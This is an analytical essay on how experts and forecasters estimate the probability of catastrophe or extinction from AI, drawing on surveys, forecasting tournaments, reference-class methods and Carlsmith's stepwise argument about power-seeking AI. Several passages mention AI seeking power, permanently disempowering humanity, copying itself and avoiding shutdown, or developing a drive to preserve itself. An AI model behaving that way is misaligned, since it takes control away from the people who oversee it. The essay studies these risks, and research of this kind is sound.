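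The gap exists mainly because the two panels judged different events. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Their threshold for deaths is about 800 times lower than LEAP's, and by their definition a catastrophe need not kill anyone. They had set the financial threshold at $10 billion in a pilot study, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

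LEAP's smaller disaster is a closer match, since $100 billion of damage also qualifies. The experts gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 if it came at all. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, well within the range of the Delphi figures. But LEAP's event also includes accidents that kill as few as 50 people.

The Delphi experts' estimates also depended on the precautions they assumed. When they assumed that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues described these efforts only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

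They also reported means, whereas LEAP reports medians. If nine experts give a disaster a 1% chance and a tenth gives it 91%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10%. The mean reflects the tenth expert's view, which may be correct, but it can hide the fact that nearly everyone else disagreed.

The answer format may also have raised the experts' estimates. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the experts' average for the worst risk on the list. Saeri and colleagues didn't test how much the format affected the estimates.

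Recruitment probably pushed the figures up too. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, for instance at an AI laboratory or a safety organisation, or at least three research contributions on AI governance and risk. Some put themselves forward, and each person rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. People who dismiss a risk, such as deception by AI, are unlikely to spend two years studying it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and most worried about their own subjects.

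Combining the figures would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several headings. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years only if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

The study gives little reason to rank any one of the panel's top five risks above the others. Three risks tied for first place with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, and the next two scored 3.47 and 3.44. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

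### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

For several years, the most widely quoted figure was a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals. One version of a question concerned the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes.

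That question has no deadline. Another group of respondents received a version that added "within the next 100 years", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives their mean as 14.4%. Respondents may have thought nearly all the danger would come within a century, or paid little attention to the deadline. Across the survey's questions about very bad outcomes, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%.

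Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. The researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The answer format mattered as well. On the question about tasks, people who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave the chance for fixed years implied 34 years. If the way a question is asked can shift specialists' forecasts about their own field by decades, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys of extinction risk may mean very little.

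About 68% of the survey's respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those people still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Critics have asked whether the people who replied were typical. Only 15% of those contacted took part, according to AI Impacts, which runs the survey. Half of those who answered the main extinction question gave 5% or more. Among everyone contacted, that share would be about 7.5% if all the people who didn't reply would have given less than 5%, and about 92.5% if they would all have given 5% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't work out the true share from the replies alone.

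Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey's questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that their framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many sceptics refused for the same reason, the survey overstates researchers' concern. Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

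Self-selection can make a large difference. When organisers put nearly the same question to the audience before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Two more years of AI progress and small changes to the question may explain part of the difference, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be worried already.

Researchers who aren't prompted to think about extinction seldom name it as their main worry. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) reports that it was not an existential threat. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about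 misinformation, which is already happening. Views on policy are also a poor guide to probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, a view someone might hold with a P(doom) of 1% or of 50%.

### The 2022 tournament

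The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave people months to think and argue, whereas a survey collects first reactions. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams from their own group, then joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally saw another team's arguments.

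The tournament's organisers could not reward correct predictions of extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the prize. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that participants could instead win money for arguments that persuaded others, for accurate forecasts of smaller events, such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for correctly guessing what other participants would say. This last method rewards careful thought without waiting until 2100, but it would also reward a person who correctly guessed that everyone else shared the same mistake.

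The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave extinction caused by AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance, while the median AI expert gave it 3%, about eight times as much. The two groups were closer where history offers some guidance. With centuries of pandemic records available, superforecasters gave a very deadly pandemic from a natural germ a 4% chance and experts gave it 8%. They disagreed most about events that have never happened, including a global nuclear war, a pandemic from an engineered germ and a catastrophe caused by AI.

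Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought the tournament had given the subject too little attention. There were 59 questions, and the organisers encouraged people to work on at least 15. He met only a fraction of the participants, but noticed nobody among them with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype like that of earlier decades, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, but when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most of them kept their forecasts.

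Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had estimated a 33% chance of extinction by AI. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, still several times the experts' median. He thought the participants were capable and the incentives reasonable, but he found their arguments weak when he read McCluskey's account of them. Anyone who uses such a poll faces a similar choice between trusting people for their record and judging their reasons directly.

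### Why debate did not close the gap

If McCluskey was right, people with more time and only one topic might have come closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk.

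Over eight weeks, participants read background material, talked online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the arguments in the project were not the reason.

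Lack of effort therefore can't explain much of the gap, and simple misunderstanding can't either, since each side could summarise the other's case well. One reader of the report did notice, though, that the concerned group began its summary of its own view with the claim that humanity survives only if many things go right, and that the sceptics left this claim out of their version.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet for the median pair of opponents, one of the top cruxes would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 points by only about 1.2 points. The concerned participants mostly expected to learn more from the results of research on making AI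 pursue human aims, while the sceptics expected to learn more from real demonstrations of lethal technology or of AI seeking power.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, helps explain why a single finding would change a sceptic's estimate so little. Under the rule, a finding multiplies a person's odds by the number of times likelier that finding is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would therefore need evidence that is 208 times likelier if a catastrophe is coming. An alarming test result that was ten times likelier would raise the sceptic's estimate only to about 1.2%.

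The groups disagreed much more about what would follow the arrival of powerful AI than about whether it would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

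The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe effects included extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being. The groups' estimates are this close partly because the period is longer and partly because the outcome is broader, and both changed at once. Still, a person who gives a 0.12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 may be far from confident that AI will turn out well for humanity.

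The two groups reached these estimates from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the report thought that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably too weak to rely on. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from theory, because there can be no past example to cite.

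Superforecasters mostly earn their records on questions that resolve within a year or two, where it is usually right to expect little change. The first commenter's point would be stronger if those records came from questions about major breaks with the past. The second commenter's point explains why concerned people rely on long arguments, but it doesn't make those arguments more reliable.

Other AI experts also divide according to how they picture AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters. One cluster saw AI as a tool that humans can control and tended to agree that we can always switch it off, while the other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned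 about them.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety research explains part of the scepticism. Only 21% of the experts surveyed said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

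Field also gave each person one of four short texts to read, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None clearly changed people's views. A five-minute text is a weak test of persuasion, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also hardly changed their views after 80 hours of work.

### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI results: scores on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), and the date when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities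 each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On each of the four questions, experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that superforecasters had. But the questions aren't independent tests, since a general speed-up in AI would make forecasts too low on all of them.

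On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI could partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress rather than a better understanding of the subject.

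Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

The typical participant nevertheless failed to beat two simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Until a disaster happens, a forecaster who always predicts that none will occur can score very well for the same reason.

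The median of people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the top sixth. It may have been slightly more accurate than a prediction of no change, but it was no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Taking the median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, as they did about AI progress.

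The institute had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters hold particular views about long-term risk. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter didn't give AI extinction a much lower probability than everyone else, so the results give no reason to favour either side. They also don't show that the two sides judge AI risk equally well, because 38 short-term questions on a few subjects may not measure the skill needed to judge it.

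### Later forecasts of AI progress

People continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened by October 2026. These included his own forecasts, as he had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year earlier.

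Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. AI passed that mark in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $100 billion in July.

The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like those of the Millennium Prize, which offers $1 million for each of a handful of famous problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Some experts had come much closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance of such a solution by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

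Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. On this evidence, dismissing their forecasts of AI capabilities as sales talk would have been a mistake, but they could still be wrong about danger, or have an interest in being wrong about it.

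Todd's comparison is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. In March 2025 he had argued that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the finding that AI moved faster than expected suits his case. But he gives dates and numbers for most of his claims, and he reports his own misses, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects better than its technical progress. Most expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he finds there has been none.

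### From AI progress to AI risk

These errors don't prove that superforecasters also underestimate the risk of catastrophe, because a forecast of catastrophe combines a judgment of how soon very powerful AI will exist with a judgment of what it will do. The tournament's superforecasters later answered a question that assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board) exists by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. Even if they were completely wrong about the timing, by their own reasoning they would need to raise their estimate only to 1%, a third of the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what happens once such AI exists, which benchmark scores can't settle.

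Faster progress still gives many people a reason to raise their estimates. The LEAP experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so anyone who accepts their conditional forecasts and now thinks rapid progress is more likely than before should expect more danger. How much more depends on how strongly recent results support the rapid scenario. That scenario also requires AI to match the best humans at physical tasks, and spectacular results in mathematics are only weak evidence that it will.

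A forecaster can also underestimate AI progress and overestimate the danger. Suppose he gave powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, for a total risk of 3%. If AI arrives sooner than he expected but is easier to control, the right figures might be 90% and 1%, for a total risk of 0.9%. His estimate of the risk would then have been about three times too high.

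Surviving to 2100 would tell us little about whose estimate of AI extinction risk was better. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not wipe out humanity by then, and the experts gave 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two estimates would end up with 50.7% confidence in the superforecasters' estimate. The evidence would favour that estimate by a factor of 20 only if humanity survived about 112 independent dangers about which the two groups disagreed in the same way. The final estimates in the adversarial collaboration were further apart, at 0.12% and 20%, but survival would still favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.25.

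Questions that resolve sooner can show more clearly which group is more accurate. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. Either way, it will mainly be evidence about who is better at forecasting AI progress.

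Forecasts about how governments respond to danger may help too, although whether they come true can depend on their exact wording. In June 2026 the LEAP experts gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count as a restriction on first release because Anthropic had already released both models.

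## Can the probability of an unprecedented disaster be estimated at all?

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% could both be baseless. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a model of how the event would happen, or by asking people to trust the forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for extinction by AI. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they welcome forecasts of AI's test results or its effects on jobs. They object that governments might restrict people's freedom because of numbers that nobody can justify.

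### Counting past cases

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of records might change such an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. They see no usable records for AI. People have proposed using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

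Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected a large number of reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction. Some of the results, for a period of 50 years, were:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species arrived | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that people feared | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
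| Consumer products with serious defects | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from existing AI systems, extrapolated to everyone's death | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The highest average is about 1,200 times the lowest. The result also depends on the type of average. For the displaced species, the ordinary mean is 6.7%, but the geometric mean, which gives small values more influence, is 0.5%.

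Counting inventions raises a further problem, because no invention has ever wiped out humanity and the plain frequency is therefore zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard correction that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After n harmless inventions, the estimate for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven harmless inventions give an estimate of 6.25%, and 81 give 0.61%, close to the two ends of the range in the table. Someone who treats all nuclear technology as one invention will count fewer inventions than someone who lists reactors, fission bombs and hydrogen bombs separately. The same history can therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

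Failed predictions of doom are another popular reference class. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), the blogger Liam Robins noted that religious prophets, Malthusians and people who expected nuclear war had all been wrong so far, and reduced his estimate by a quarter. He withdrew the reduction in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026). He now thought most of those predictions came from people who knew little about the science, so the proper class was leading experts who warn that their own field could cause extinction. Nuclear weapons were the only case he could name besides AI. The formula above gives 25% for one harmless case, compared with 0.1% for 499 failed prophecies.

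No technology has killed a tenth of humanity, and if one had, plenty of people would have been left to record it. Robins therefore went too far in also arguing that humanity's survival is no evidence at all, since nobody can look back on an extinction.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that every one-off event has this problem to some degree, as they admit. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that it arises on every interpretation of probability, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* uses his point against P(doom). No country had left the euro before the Greek debt crisis of 2015, but Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, pointed out that a Greek exit could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Forecasters can consult several such classes and see how closely the results agree.

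Different reference classes give very different estimates of the risk from AI. Freitas-Groff's overall range for the probability of extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700, and depends on subjective choices about which classes to use and how to weight them. Freitas-Groff concludes that the classes justify concern but mostly don't support a probability of doom above one half, which seems fair. Someone who estimates one in a billion, or 90%, needs an argument strong enough to outweigh these comparisons, but the comparisons can't be used to decide whether 0.1% or 5% is the better estimate.

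Counting past trials doesn't work much better for estimating when AGI will arrive. An older report for Open Philanthropy treated each year of research, each researcher's year of work or each increase in computing power as a trial that might have produced AGI. Its central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, but other assumptions that its author found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

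### Calculating from a model

The risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact can be estimated well because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relation between size and frequency to impacts that nobody has seen. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting estimate because it concerns a purely physical system.

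Human behaviour is harder to extrapolate, even with plenty of data. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the chance that an attack kills at least a given number of people falls along a nearly straight line. Extending that line to the whole of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extension covers another seven. Changing the slope by 0.5 therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 3,000, and the slope varied by more than that during the 50 years studied.

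AI has no such line to extend, so people who want to calculate its risk usually split the route to disaster into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same steps to superforecasters. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares the two sets of answers:

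| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
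| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six steps | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The table shows where the two sides disagree, which the totals of 5% and 0.2% alone do not. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Their total is lower because they expected people to contain the damage, and because fewer of them regarded a permanent loss of human power as an existential catastrophe. As Carlsmith observes, that last question is largely ethical, so a good forecasting record is little help in answering it.

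Recent AI progress bears mainly on the first two steps. If Carlsmith had given both 100%, his total would have been 9.9%, about twice the original. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% within a year or so of the report, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his argument.

When the superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole sequence directly, their median was 1%, five times the result of multiplying their median probabilities for the individual steps. Part of the difference may come from multiplying medians, since the median answer for each step can come from a different person. The forecasters may also have failed to imagine, when judging each step, that all the earlier steps had already happened.

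Multiplying the probabilities of several steps as if they were independent can produce a very large error. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. But a candidate who clears several hurdles is probably strong and should find the next one easier. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, who clears each hurdle 90% of the time, or a weak one, who clears each 10% of the time. His chance at the first hurdle is still 50%, but his chance of clearing all six is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%.

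The same could hold for AI. If systems turn out to be much harder to align than people expect, they will probably also do more damage and be harder to stop. A forecaster who considers each step separately will miss this.

The framing of the steps can also favour one side. In a review of Carlsmith's report, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that it lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, instead of what must go right for humanity to reach safety. If catastrophe requires six things that each have a 50% chance, its probability is 1.6%. If safety requires six things that each have a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. In the comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith had already accepted that splitting a claim into steps has real dangers, but he replied to another commenter that people who don't split a claim can overlook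 how many things it requires. He had also added an appendix with fewer steps, some of them framed the opposite way. This is a sensible check, because a forecaster whose answer changes greatly between the two versions has reason to distrust both.

Even if correct, the product of Carlsmith's probabilities covers only the path his steps describe. Those steps leave out a war fought with AI weapons or a virus engineered with AI's help. If such routes carried an independent 3% risk, the total risk, including his 5%, would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9%.

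### Averages of uncertain steps

Forecasters are often unsure of each step by a factor of ten or more, and their final estimate depends heavily on how they average over that uncertainty. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund, held an essay contest on AI risk. One entrant asked 42 people for the probability of each step towards a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming somebody builds AGI. A calculation that ignored the spread of their answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The entrant then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The entrant's headline figure, 1.6%, was the geometric mean of the odds.

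But the geometric mean is the wrong average if the products represent different ways the world might be. Suppose two theories seem equally likely, and the risk is 0.1% under one and 20% under the other. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 10%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%. The geometric mean can be reasonable for the different task of combining several experts' opinions, since it stops one extreme answer from dominating. The simulation shows that the typical result can be far below the average, so a person could sensibly think that the risk is probably under 3% and still give catastrophe a much higher overall probability.

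Robins is an unusually clear case because he published his arithmetic each time. In June 2025 he assigned a probability to each of a list of reasons why AI might not cause doom, and arrived at a 30.63% risk by 2040. He multiplied this by 0.75 for the failed predictions of doom, by 0.2 because superforecasters saw little risk, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem alarmed, which gave 2.76%. The show notes to Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* record that within two weeks he had changed the published figure to 3.38%. The same three reductions would give that figure from a step-by-step estimate of 37.5%. His estimate rose from 3% to 8% in the debate that those notes accompany, and in August 2026 he published 17.42%.

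Little of the increase came from new evidence about AI. By then his step-by-step estimate had risen only to 42.22%, which the original reductions would have turned into 3.8%. Most of the change came from a new method. Robins dropped the reductions for failed predictions and for the calm of insiders, many of whom had since voiced alarm. He also stopped multiplying by 0.2 for the superforecasters. Instead he took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their median of 0.88% and 40% on his own figure:

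0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins was right to abandon the old method. He had multiplied probabilities by what he called Bayes factors, which should multiply odds. As a commenter on the 2025 post pointed out, the three reductions together would have limited his answer to 9% even if his own argument had made doom certain. The new method also has problems. The 0.88% is the superforecasters' estimate for a global catastrophe by 2050, which isn't the same event as doom. Robins admits that the 60% weight he gave the superforecasters is largely arbitrary, and with a weight of 80% he would have got 9.1%. If he had kept the 60% but averaged the logarithms of the odds, he would have got 4.9%. A reader who saw only the headlines would think he had become six times as worried in 14 months.

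### When the argument itself is wrong

People who calculate a risk give the probability of disaster on the assumption that their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. If the disaster happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so the two possibilities add up:

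P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one of them, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts a disaster at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very convincing and gives it only a 0.1% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks the disaster unlikely, at one in a thousand. The total is then 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

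The formula also lowers high estimates. Suppose an author argues that AI has a 90% chance of causing extinction. A reader gives the argument a 30% chance of being sound and would put the risk at 2% if it is unsound. The reader's probability should be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.284, or about 28%.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all checked papers as closely as the leading journals do. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Arguments can fail because the theory is wrong, because the model leaves something out, or because someone makes an arithmetic mistake. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues thought risk analysts were probably more careful, but still considered one error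 per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate.

They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the one-in-a-billion estimate could be taken at face value, the 10% chance that they were right would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

The formula still requires judgment because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can supply the probability that the model itself is wrong, or the risk if it is. In the example above, someone who thinks the risk under a flawed argument is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 will estimate the overall risk at about 1 in 90 million. The formula therefore gives a good reason to disbelieve a tiny calculated risk, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate to replace it.

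The chance that an argument about AI risk is flawed is far higher than 0.1%. If someone gives Carlsmith's 5% estimate a weight of one-fifth and would otherwise say 1%, their combined estimate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. Someone who gives it the same weight but would otherwise say 20% ends up at 17%. These different starting points may be why sceptics and concerned experts can study the same argument for weeks and barely change their minds.

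### The record of expert safety estimates

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. They calculated that such a reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and the test went ahead. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report the following year, but still recommended further work because the problem was complex and the experimental basis was weak. Later tests above ground, some more than a thousand times as powerful, didn't ignite the atmosphere.

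The same laboratory made a serious error with the Castle Bravo test of March 1954. Its designers had every reason to be careful and worked in one of the most exact sciences, but they predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the theory but left lithium-7 reactions out of their model, and those reactions supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

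The Space Shuttle shows how far estimates can differ within one organisation. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Challenger, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 274 years and expect to lose only one. The Shuttle flew 135 times before the programme ended in 2011, and two of those flights ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68.

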